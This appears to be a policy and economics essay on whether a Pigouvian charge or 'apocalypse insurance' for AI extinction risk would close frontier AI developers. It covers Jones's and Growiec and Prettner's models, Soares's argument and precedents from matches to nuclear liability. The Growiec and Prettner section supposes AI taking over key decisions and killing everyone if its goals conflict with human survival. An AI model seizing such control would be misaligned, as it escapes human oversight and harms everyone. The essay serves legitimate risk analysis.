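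Suppose a developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year, which is 2 per cent of the gains from its work. The total gains are then $500 billion a year. Suppose the work also creates a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction. If extinction is valued as a loss of $82 quadrillion, the expected loss is $82 billion a year, and the world is $418 billion a year better off with the developer operating. But a charge equal to the expected loss would be about eight times the developer's profit, so the developer would close.

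On these figures, closure is a mistake at any annual risk between 1 in 8 million, where the charge uses up the developer's profit, and 1 in 164,000, where the expected loss equals the whole gain. The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000 is above that range, so closure would be right even if the developer received credit for every benefit. Closure would be a mistake at that risk if profits grew to the $150 billion a year that the market value of OpenAI and Anthropic implies, and if those profits were 2 per cent of the gains. The gains would then be $7.5 trillion a year, well above the $4.1 trillion charge based on the superforecasters' estimate. The 2 per cent is Nordhaus's average for past inventions, and nobody knows whether it will hold for AI.

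Economists usually reply that a government should tax the harm and subsidise the benefit separately. In the example, it would charge the developer $82 billion and pay it $490 billion for the gains that go to others. The developer would stay open, as it should. A government can also pay for benefits after they appear, which makes them easier to measure than a risk of extinction. But the developer owes the charge in advance, so its investors would have to trust later governments to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials would also have to work out how much one company's AI contributed to a new drug or a rise in wages, and the company would gain a dollar for every dollar of benefit it persuaded them to count.

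Much of the gap between AI's benefits and what developers keep may need no subsidy. They keep so little partly because competition holds their prices down, and a charge on every developer would let them all raise prices together. Customers who gain far more from AI than they pay would keep buying. A subsidy is needed mainly for benefits that nobody can charge for, such as a scientific discovery that anyone can use. Nordhaus's 2 per cent figure therefore overstates how often a full charge would close a worthwhile developer.

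### A small chance of ruin and a large chance of utopia

The commenter who calculated the $100 billion premium in a reply to Nate Soares's post on apocalypse insurance raised a more extreme case. An unaffordable premium might prevent something with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a perfect, permanent utopia.

If the remaining 0.62 per cent leaves things as they are, the gamble is worth taking as long as utopia is at least 0.4 per cent better than the future people would otherwise have. Utopia would easily meet that condition, so the objection succeeds if its probabilities are right. Its weak point is the 99 per cent chance of utopia, for which the commenter gives no evidence. With a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of utopia, utopia would have to be 11 per cent better.

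The commenter also considered letting developers pay with part of the utopia. A company that planned to keep 10 per cent of the universe could keep 9 per cent and give humanity the other 1 per cent, which would be worth far more than $100 billion. But this would only reallocate hypothetical wealth, and the company would go on endangering everyone just as much as before.

### Jones on growth and extinction

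In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk greater wealth would justify. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI permanently raises everyone's consumption by about 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times their annual consumption of $40,000.

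One more year of using the AI therefore gives this American an extra $4,000 of consumption in every future year. The 1 per cent risk costs $2,500 for every future year, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is $5,000 and society should stop immediately.

Society should not go on using the AI for ever even at 1 per cent, because as people become richer they value another year of life more and another television less. It should stop when

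value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, this happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How soon people reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which economists write as γ and which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for wellbeing, with c as consumption relative to today's:

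wellbeing = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

He chooses the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. If γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5. If γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the last term, so wellbeing has no ceiling and rises by the same amount with every doubling of consumption.

When γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction over that time. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, with a total risk of 2 per cent.

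Jones admits that he made up the annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent. His fuller model needs no assumed risk because it calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the death rate may also halve. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

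| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even unlimited consumption justifies only a modest risk when γ is 2, because it raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a one-in-seven chance of extinction if people otherwise stayed as rich as they are now. Since they would become richer anyway, the acceptable risk is half that, or 7.1 per cent.

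Assuming 10 per cent growth is also optimistic about AI. If AI only doubled growth to 4 per cent and saved no lives, Jones's formula would give an acceptable risk of 2.5 per cent when γ is 2 and 1 per cent when it is 3. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) puts the limit at "2% or less" for both values of γ, even with faster growth.

Jones has good reason to prefer a γ above 1. A γ of 1 or below implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption, which he finds unappealing. He wonders in the slides whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than most people. If they are, the heads of AI companies may sincerely favour gambles that the public would reject, and a charge based on the public's values would correct for this.

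People would also set different limits on risk depending on how much they consume. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years of consumption, and should accept an annual risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 per cent. A charge based on American values could therefore stop a technology that poorer people would reasonably want if they received their share of the growth, as Jones assumes they would.

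### Longer lives

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent when γ is 2. Extra years of life do not lose value as quickly as extra consumption does, and an individual cares only about the total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI.

Most of the increase comes from a lower discount rate. Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year plus the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future a third more valuable and would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction even if nobody became richer. Jones's assumption is extreme, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but a much smaller improvement also matters. If AI brought 10 per cent growth and cut the death rate by only a tenth, his formula would give an acceptable risk of 9.7 per cent when γ is 2 and 6.8 per cent when it is 3.

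The best economic argument against closing the industry is that closure could also lead to deaths. This argument applies only to lives that dangerous AI would save and other methods would not. Researchers already use specialised AI to predict protein shapes and look for drugs. If such systems could find most of the cures, society could close the frontier developers and still get most of the benefit.

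Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. He notes that adopting the second view would lower the acceptable risk.

Giving more weight to future people can change the result in either direction. With unlimited consumption, no change in the death rate and a γ of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. The birth rate stays the same in this model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and Jones counts all the additional people. In a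 simpler example without discounting, he keeps births constant and doubles the length of each life. The population doubles, and a society that wants to maximise total wellbeing should accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

These results give little support for haste. Someone who barely discounts the future loses little if longer lives come a few decades later, so even a small reduction in the risk would be worth the wait.

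### Growiec and Prettner on takeover

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026). They compare a world in which people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes over the most important decisions and growth reaches, for example, 30 per cent. They think explosive growth requires a takeover, because human decisions would be too slow. In their model, everyone dies immediately if the AI's goals conflict with human survival.

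With a γ of 2 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should accept the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 100,000. If extinction were certain, it would have to be at least 379 years away for the takeover to be worthwhile. When γ is 1, the same society should accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after 42 years.

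The limit of 1 in 100,000 would justify closure on almost any forecast, but it is thousands of times lower than Jones's limit for the same γ. The reason appears to be a choice of units. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, wellbeing is 1 − 1/C when γ is 2, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their results follow only if C is about 47,000 today. That looks like a yearly income in dollars, which would mean that a person can survive on one dollar a year. Wellbeing is then already 99.998 per cent of its maximum, so growth can add almost nothing.

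It also makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If C is 7 instead, a year of life has the same value as in Jones's model, and Growiec and Prettner's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 8 per cent. The stricter limit is therefore weak evidence for closure. This problem is much smaller in their results for a γ of 1, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption.

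Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would give up for safety. When γ is 1, people who already expected the 30 per cent growth would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption that grows by 30 per cent a year multiplies eightfold in about seven years, so they would reach any given level of consumption about seven years later. People who would accept a 45 per cent risk if they had no choice would still give up a large share of their consumption to reduce it.

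The paper also replies to Jones's argument about longer lives. AI might reduce other dangers to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it might also increase them, and natural causes would probably take hundreds of thousands of years to end the species. This does not answer Jones, whose argument concerns ordinary deaths. In his model, 1 per cent of people die each year, a rate thousands of times the annual risk of extinction from natural causes.

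### Which results support closure

The table below compares the models' limits with the forecasts of the tournament superforecasters (0.38 per cent), the tournament's AI experts (3 per cent) and the latest AI Impacts survey (10 per cent, including disempowerment).

| Model and assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2 | 0.001% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
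| Jones, γ = 3 | 1.9% | Develop | Stop | Stop |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 4.9% | Develop | Develop | Stop |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2, with Jones's value of life | About 8% | Develop | Develop | Stop |
| Jones, γ = 3, half the death rate | 26.5% | Develop | Develop | Develop |
| Jones, γ about 1 | 35% | Develop | Develop | Develop |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1 | 45% | Develop | Develop | Develop |

At the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, a charge based on a loss of $82 quadrillion would close OpenAI and Anthropic, although development is worthwhile in every row of the table except the first. If AI brought the growth assumed in those rows, closing the companies would be a mistake, and the government would have to reduce the charge or subsidise the benefits. If the risk is 10 per cent, closure is right when γ is 2 or 3, unless AI also greatly extends life. The models cannot show how likely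 the benefits are. If AI brought no extra growth and saved no lives, no risk of extinction would be acceptable.

These limits also come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, whereas a charge lets developers return when their systems are safer. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further. Waiting ten years for AI that halves the death rate raises each person's chance of dying in the meantime by roughly 5 percentage points. If we ignore the lost growth, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces extinction risk by more than about 5 percentage points. That is possible if the risk today is 10 per cent but not if it is 0.38 per cent. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's model to examine such pauses. Its results have favoured a pause under some assumptions since a coding error was corrected in August 2025.

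### Paying for safety while development continues

Jones later assumed that companies will develop AI and asked how much society should spend on making it safer. In the January 2025 draft of *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, he sets the chance of extinction after ten years at 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With a life valued at $10 million, a γ of 2 and no weight on future generations, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent and was zero in a third of them.

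The 15.8 per cent looks too high for these assumptions. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return less than half their cost. Jones values the removal of all the removable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 per cent for ten years would cost almost 160 per cent. In the draft, Jones seems to count ten years of sacrifice as one. With a 10 per cent risk, the same $85,000 would buy a reduction in risk worth $250,000, and heavy spending would be justified.

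In the published version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), Jones makes the more cautious claim that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of his cases. This is easier to defend, because spending 1 per cent for ten years would cost about $8,500 per American and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assumed a slightly larger reduction from a much cheaper set of measures.

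Jones ends his draft by asking whether the government should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax would raise money only if the industry kept running and buying chips. But 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). That is nearly three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so trying to collect it all from those two companies would close them.

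## Past cases in which a tax or insurance price stopped an activity, or would have

Governments have taxed activities out of existence, but none did so because it had calculated the harm and found that nobody could pay for it. In the clearest American case, Congress taxed poisonous matches heavily enough to end their manufacture. Researchers have calculated full charges for nuclear accidents and for pandemics that start in laboratories, but no government has levied one.

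### The tax on poisonous matches

Match factories once used white phosphorus, whose fumes gave workers phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw", a disease in which the jawbone slowly died. According to Ward's *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (1926), European governments tried ventilation rules, dental inspections and shorter hours, but new cases kept appearing. In 1906 seven countries, including Germany and France, signed a treaty banning white phosphorus matches.

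In the United States, nearly everyone concerned wanted a ban too, but Congress at that time had no power to regulate manufacturing within a state, and no state wanted to act first because its factories might move elsewhere. Congress could tax, however, and *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set a rate of two cents per hundred matches. Before the First World War, the best Japanese matches cost $12 to $13 for 7,200 boxes at the port of Kobe. Even if each box had held only ten matches, the American tax on them would have been $14.40, more than their price.

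Congress meant to close the industry and did not rely on the tax alone. Manufacturers had to register, post a bond and put a tax stamp on every package, and those who cheated could lose their factories. Congress also banned imports from January 1913 and exports from January 1914. American production stopped when the tax took effect in July 1913, so the tax raised almost no revenue. Avi-Yonah considers that ideal for a regulatory tax.

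The manufacturers could give up white phosphorus because they could sell a safe match instead. The Diamond Match Company held the patent for it and let its competitors use it. The public could still buy matches, and the industry survived.

But the tax applied only to matches. Phossy jaw later reappeared among fireworks workers, and in 1925 Ward found three fireworks plants that still used white phosphorus. A charge on large AI training runs could leave a similar gap if developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

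### When a tax becomes a penalty

Congress soon tried the same method on child labour. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept goods made by children out of interstate trade. Congress responded in 1919 with a tax of 10 per cent of a year's net profit on factories that employed children under 14 or worked older children too long, and on mines that employed children under 16. Congress wanted companies to dismiss the children rather than close. Drexel Furniture, in North Carolina, had to pay $6,312.79 for employing one boy under 14, and sued to get the money back.

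In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Supreme Court sided with the company. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the payment was a penalty, which Congress could not impose under its power to tax. An employer owed the same share of its profit for employing one child for a day as for employing 500 for a year. It owed nothing if it did not know that the child was too young, an excuse that normally applies to penalties and not to taxes. The law also let labour inspectors into the factories alongside the tax collectors. Congress did not succeed in restricting child labour until it passed a law in 1938, which the Court upheld in 1941 after adopting a broader view of Congress's power over interstate commerce.

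A tax can be high enough to stop an activity and still be a tax rather than a penalty. In 1869 the US Supreme Court upheld a 10 per cent tax on banknotes issued by state banks, which drove those notes out of circulation. In 1950 it upheld a tax of $100 an ounce on sales of marijuana to unregistered buyers, and wrote that a tax can be valid even if it deters the activity it taxes.

The Court returned to Taft's criteria in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned a payment that Americans owed if they did not buy health insurance. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that Congress could impose the payment as a tax. People owed it whether or not they knew they were breaking a rule, and the tax authority collected it without criminal prosecutions. It could also never exceed the price of insurance. Someone who earned $35,000 a year would owe about $60 a month, while a policy would cost about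 $400. The government expected four million people a year to pay instead of buying insurance, and Roberts inferred that Congress had left them a lawful choice. He did not say how high a payment must be before it becomes a penalty.

A charge on AI risk would meet some of these criteria, because it would rise with the danger and developers would owe it whether or not they knew that their systems were dangerous. But it would leave them much less choice than the health insurance payment did. At the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, and with extinction valued at $82 quadrillion, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe 38 times their revenue, whereas Drexel owed a tenth of its profit. The government could reply that the charge is a measure of harm and is not a punishment. The marijuana decision would support that argument, but the result in court would be uncertain.

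Losing that argument would matter less than it did in 1922. Congress needed the tax then because the Court would not let it restrict child labour directly. Today it can regulate most commercial activity, which almost certainly includes training and selling AI systems. In 2012 a majority of the Court refused to uphold the insurance requirement under the commerce power, but they refused because it applied to people who were doing nothing. Congress could therefore probably ban the activity outright or impose the charge as a regulatory penalty, though developers might challenge the penalty as an excessive fine.

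The remaining advantage of a tax is that the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, as Faivre and Cen note. But the rules for passing a tax this way exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Opponents could use this rule against a charge that nobody can pay, since its main effect would be to close companies.

### Full insurance for nuclear power

In April 2011, weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Günther, Karau and colleagues calculated what German plants would pay to insure against all the damage from a nuclear disaster (*Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*, 2011). They put the necessary cover at €6.09 trillion, over 2,000 times the €2.5 billion that German law required. If insurers built up this sum over 100 years, each plant's premium would be €19.5 billion a year. pv magazine's *True cost of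 nuclear examined in new study* (2011) gives the operators' profit as about €1 million a day per plant, or €365 million a year, so the premium would have been about 53 times the profit.

Günther and colleagues also expressed the premium as an addition to the price of nuclear electricity:

| Time to build up the cover | Lowest addition per kWh | Highest addition per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | €0.139 | €2.36 |
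| 10 years | €3.96 | €67.30 |

German electricity then cost about €0.05 per kilowatt-hour wholesale and €0.25 for households. Even the lowest addition would have nearly quadrupled the wholesale price, and no operator could have sold much electricity with any of the higher additions.

These premiums don't depend on how likely a disaster is. The €19.5 billion is the amount that a plant would have to save each year, at 2 per cent interest, to have €6.09 trillion after a century:

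€6.09 trillion × 0.02 ÷ (1.02^100 − 1) = €19.5 billion

The lowest and highest additions differ by a factor of 17, the number of German reactors. The lowest appears to be the cost if all the reactors shared one fund, and the highest the cost if each had its own. With 1,000 years to save, a plant would need to pay only about €306 a year. Ordinary insurers instead charge roughly the expected loss each year, whether or not the payments would ever add up to the full cover.

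A Pigouvian charge would multiply the €6.09 trillion by the annual probability of a disaster. The break-even risk for a plant with a profit of €365 million is

€365 million ÷ €6.09 trillion = about 1 in 16,700 a year

By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents in the worst category, Chernobyl and Fukushima. One accident about every 7,500 reactor-years, at €6.09 trillion each, gives a charge of €812 million a year, more than twice the profit. But these two accidents cost far less than €6.09 trillion. *Mitigation and Transfer of Risks* (Fackler, 2024) puts the cost of Fukushima at several hundred billion euros. If a disaster costs €300 billion, the charge falls to €40 million a year, and the plant can stay open. The €19.5 billion premium is therefore weak evidence that a correctly set charge would have closed German nuclear power.

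Germany never imposed such a premium. The German Renewable Energy Federation commissioned the study to inform public debate about the cost of nuclear energy. Germany's last reactors closed in 2023 under a law that ended nuclear power, not because of the price of insurance.

A very different sponsor, the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, commissioned a study that reached the opposite conclusion about new reactors. The federation's *Study shows in figures for the first time* (2026) reports that Hato Schmeiser, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, calculated theoretical premiums of 0.000009 to 0.00009 centimes per kilowatt-hour. If new reactors generated 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, premiums for the whole country would total 2,700 to 27,000 francs annually. The lowest German figure is over 100,000 times the highest Swiss one.

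Better technology explains only a small part of this gap, since the Swiss study assumes that severe accidents are 10 to 100 times less likely in the new reactors. Most of it arises because the German calculation ignores the probability of an accident, while the Swiss one uses a tiny probability. If an accident cost 100 billion francs, a total premium of 27,000 francs would imply one accident in 3.7 million years for all the new reactors together. Nobody can check such a calculated rate against experience, and Fackler cites evidence that severe accidents may be more common than the industry claims.

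Estimates also depend on how much people dislike a small chance of an enormous loss. CE Delft's *The external costs of nucleair power* puts the uninsured risk at several million euros a year per plant if society cares only about the average loss. Allowing for risk aversion can make the cost dozens of times higher. A charge of €5 million a year would have barely reduced a German plant's profit, but €250 million would have taken two-thirds of it.

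### The American limit on nuclear liability

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price that utilities could pay, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. To keep nuclear power affordable, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which limited what operators could owe. Under the current rules, operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of around $13 billion, by Fackler's count. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the most that they can owe in one year at $24.7 million per reactor. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage beyond the pool.

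The industry has stayed open, with roughly a hundred reactors, and Congress has extended the Act to 2065. Critics call the limit a subsidy, and Regulation (2002) lists it as implicit support for the industry. The Congressional Budget Office defines the subsidy as the premium for full cover minus the premium for the cover that the law requires. At the time, the law required about $10 billion of cover.

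Published estimates of the subsidy differ widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office later put the subsidy at less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. For a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 7 cents each, that is less than $5.6 million a year.

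The estimates differ partly because they come from different sources. Dubin and Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums insurers charged for a small amount of cover to far larger losses. If insurers add a margin because they are unsure of the risk, this method may magnify that margin too. The Congressional Budget Office relied on studies by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. None of these estimates is based on the price of a full-cover policy, because nobody sells one.

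### Pricing dangerous virus research

The proposal that most resembles a charge on AI concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, for example by making bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Such work may help them prepare for a pandemic, but an escaped virus could start one. In *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed that research budgets include the cost of the expected harm to the public. A laboratory could buy liability insurance, or an authority could set a price based on how many deaths the work was expected to cause. The aim was to discourage experiments whose benefits did not justify the danger, without ending the whole field.

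The price depends on a probability that scientists dispute. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. They put expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory per year. At $10 million per life, the charge would be $20 billion to $14 trillion a year. A research grant is rarely more than a few million dollars a year, so no laboratory could continue.

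Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done some of the best-known experiments, objected that these estimates ignored his laboratory's precautions. He calculated that the laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even if that pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, the charge would be about $485,000 a year, which a large grant could cover. Whether the charge would close the laboratory therefore depends on whose probability the authority accepts.

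Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on recorded infections in other laboratories, which may have had weaker precautions than Fouchier's. His estimate has a more serious weakness, because to reach such a low probability he had to assume that several precautions would almost never fail together. One careless worker or a badly run laboratory could make more than one fail.

No government has adopted the proposal. The United States had already paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014. It replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017 and ordered a new halt in 2025. Officials made these yes-or-no decisions without first agreeing on the expected number of deaths.

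### Insurers and the use of AI in 2026

Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks, although no government has asked them to. CSIS reports that by April 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies. W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, proposed refusing any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited".

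Withdrawing insurance can stop an activity if insurance is compulsory, but only until somebody else provides it. One example is Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies tried to stop Iran's oil exports by cutting off this insurance for most of the tankers that carried Iranian crude. Exports fell sharply, partly because the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil. Japan kept importing it by having its government guarantee up to $7.6 billion for each tanker.

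Most businesses can legally use AI without insurance, and many are still covered. CSIS notes that existing policies generally cover AI because insurers wrote them before the technology became common. AIG has sought permission for an AI exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Developers operate with very little cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover, although it faces claims for billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

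The claim also does not match sales in 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 48 per cent between the second and third quarters, after regulators had approved most of the exclusions. A small clinic or engineering firm that gave up a plan to use AI because its insurer objected would not be visible in these figures, and more policies may exclude AI when they come up for renewal. CSIS presents a sudden halt to AI adoption as a worst case. Its claim is more plausible as a warning about smaller businesses that cannot pay for their own losses.

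Insurers may also return. In the autumn of 2001, insuring against terrorism seemed hopeless, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) write, but there is now a thriving market for it. The American government made this possible in 2002 by agreeing to share very large losses. It also requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack each year. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. It could improve estimates of the damage from a disaster that leaves insurers in business. But insurers in the terrorism exercise are told to assume an attack and estimate only the loss, so the government would still need another source for the probability of an AI disaster.

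### How far the cases apply to AI

| Activity | Charge | Size of the charge | Was closure intended? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus matches | 2 cents per 100 | More than the price | Yes | Production ended |
| Child labour | 10% of net profit | A tenth of profit | Of child labour, not of factories | The Supreme Court rejected the tax |
| German nuclear power | €19.5 billion a year per plant, never levied | 53 times profit | No | A separate law closed the plants |
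| American nuclear power | Premium for limited cover | An amount that operators can pay | No | The plants stayed open |
| Gain-of-function research | $20 billion to $14 trillion a year per laboratory, never levied | Thousands of times a grant, or more | No | Funding pauses and case-by-case review |
| Iranian oil shipping | No cover at any price | Not applicable | Yes | Exports fell sharply |
| Business use of AI | Growing exclusions from cover | Not applicable | No | Developers' sales kept growing |

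The match tax is the best precedent for closing an industry with a charge. Congress had already decided to eliminate the matches, so it only had to set a high enough rate and did not have to estimate the number of victims or put a value on their lives. A government that had decided to close frontier AI could do the same, but the match tax offers little guidance to a government that wants the size of the harm to determine whether the industry survives.

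The nuclear and virus calculations are closer to that aim, and disagreement over their inputs could reverse the result. The AI result is less sensitive to the choice of risk estimate. If extinction is valued at $82 quadrillion, the charge exceeds the two companies' revenue on every published estimate covered here, from the superforecasters' to Williams's. But the estimates for nuclear power and virus research are based at least partly on records of real accidents. No comparable record exists for AI, so a mistake common to all the AI estimates could explain why they all put the charge above revenue.

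Society might also lose more by shutting down frontier AI than it did by ending white phosphorus matches, because nobody has shown that safer systems could do the same job.

AI law may be unable to develop the way nuclear law did. Fackler argues that innovators would abandon their projects if they had to bear full liability for a risk that nobody understands, so society has to carry part of it at first. Germany set generous liability limits for nuclear operators in 1959 and made their liability unlimited in 1985, and European countries agreed on higher minimum amounts after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Governments could also start with a low limit for AI developers and raise it after accidents that leave most people alive, but they could not wait for an extinction to learn that the limit was too low.

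Trade is another difficulty. The match law required imported matches to have a certificate stating that they contained no white phosphorus, and customs officers could turn away a shipment without one. Similar border controls would not remove the danger from foreign AI developers.

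## Flaw or purpose: the published positions and the smaller charges proposed

Writers on AI risk disagree about what it would mean if no developer could pay its charge. Nate Soares would see it as a sign that developers have no right to continue. His critics fear that officials could use the same method to close any business they disliked. Others propose smaller charges that developers could afford, but these cover only a small part of the loss from extinction.

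### Soares on risk as theft

Soares addressed his 2023 post on apocalypse insurance to libertarians, who generally want the state to leave markets alone. He argues that they can object to dangerous AI development without giving up that view. In his example, a neighbour's factory spreads lead dust, and a libertarian can ask the neighbour to pay for the damage instead of demanding that the factory close. If the bill is high, the neighbour will look for another metal or find a way to contain the dust.

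Soares treats risks in the same way. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing ten times as much damage as they can pay for. On average one of them will have an accident, and the group can cover it if each member contributes a tenth of what they own. He calls it "just theft with extra steps" when someone takes the risk without insurance, keeping the gains if all goes well and leaving the losses to others if it does not.

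An ordinary insurance policy would be useless against extinction because the insurer would never have to pay a claim and so would sell it cheaply. Soares would therefore have developers pay in advance, to everyone they endanger, for permission to take the risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, and with each life valued at $10 million, each person would receive $500 a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic gave away all their revenue, each person would receive about $13.

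When a reader complained that the proposal was too vague, Soares agreed and said he was making a point of principle, not recommending a policy. He called risking other people's lives and property without being able to cover the loss "an indirect form of probabilistic theft". On this view, an unaffordable premium shows that developers are taking something they cannot pay for, not that the insurance is defective.

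Economists would object that developers keep only a small part of the benefits of AI, so a worthwhile project might still be unable to pay the charge. The objection matters less to Soares, who argues from consent. A customer's gain from AI does not entitle a developer to endanger someone else. But many of the people at risk would also benefit, and they should be willing to accept less than $500. Someone who expected AI to be worth $487 a year to them would accept $13 more.

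Other people might refuse any payment. One reader said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but that no amount would persuade him if he already had $50 million. If everyone had to agree, a single rich person could stop the industry. An authority could avoid this by setting a price that everyone had to accept, but then people would not be consenting, and the payment would be an ordinary tax.

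Soares would base the premium on a larger loss than $82 quadrillion, because he counts everything humanity's descendants could do with the universe. He would let developers borrow against the value they expect to create, but he questions whether they should get credit for all of it. If a slightly safer group would build the same AI two years later, the first developer adds only two years of benefits. This also weakens the objection that an unaffordable premium might prevent a utopia, because the premium might only delay it.

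Soares doubts that humanity could run such an insurance system. In practice he wants states to enforce a worldwide shutdown until developers know what they are doing.

### Discretion and invented harms

Another reader explained why a libertarian might still reject the premium. Libertarians want courts to enforce a short list of clear rules, because governments tend to expand their powers. The premium would punish developers for predicted harm, and an official would have to decide how much to predict. An official with that power could use it against many activities that ought to be free.

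A related complaint is that anyone who wants to restrict an activity can invent an external harm and demand payment for it. One reader imagined a ban on homosexuality because God might punish the whole city with a hurricane. Another replied that such cases differ from pollution. Someone who litters may admit that litter hurts wildlife and not want to pay, but the person accused of causing the hurricane denies any connection. A society can charge for harms only if it has some way to settle these disputes, such as courts that even the losers respect.

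AI falls between these examples. Nobody can measure how much a new model adds to the risk of extinction in the way doctors can measure lead in a child's blood. But many of the people who build AI believe in the danger, including some who would lose money if a government acted on it. Their belief is better evidence than exists for the hurricane, but an official could not use it to calculate a charge.

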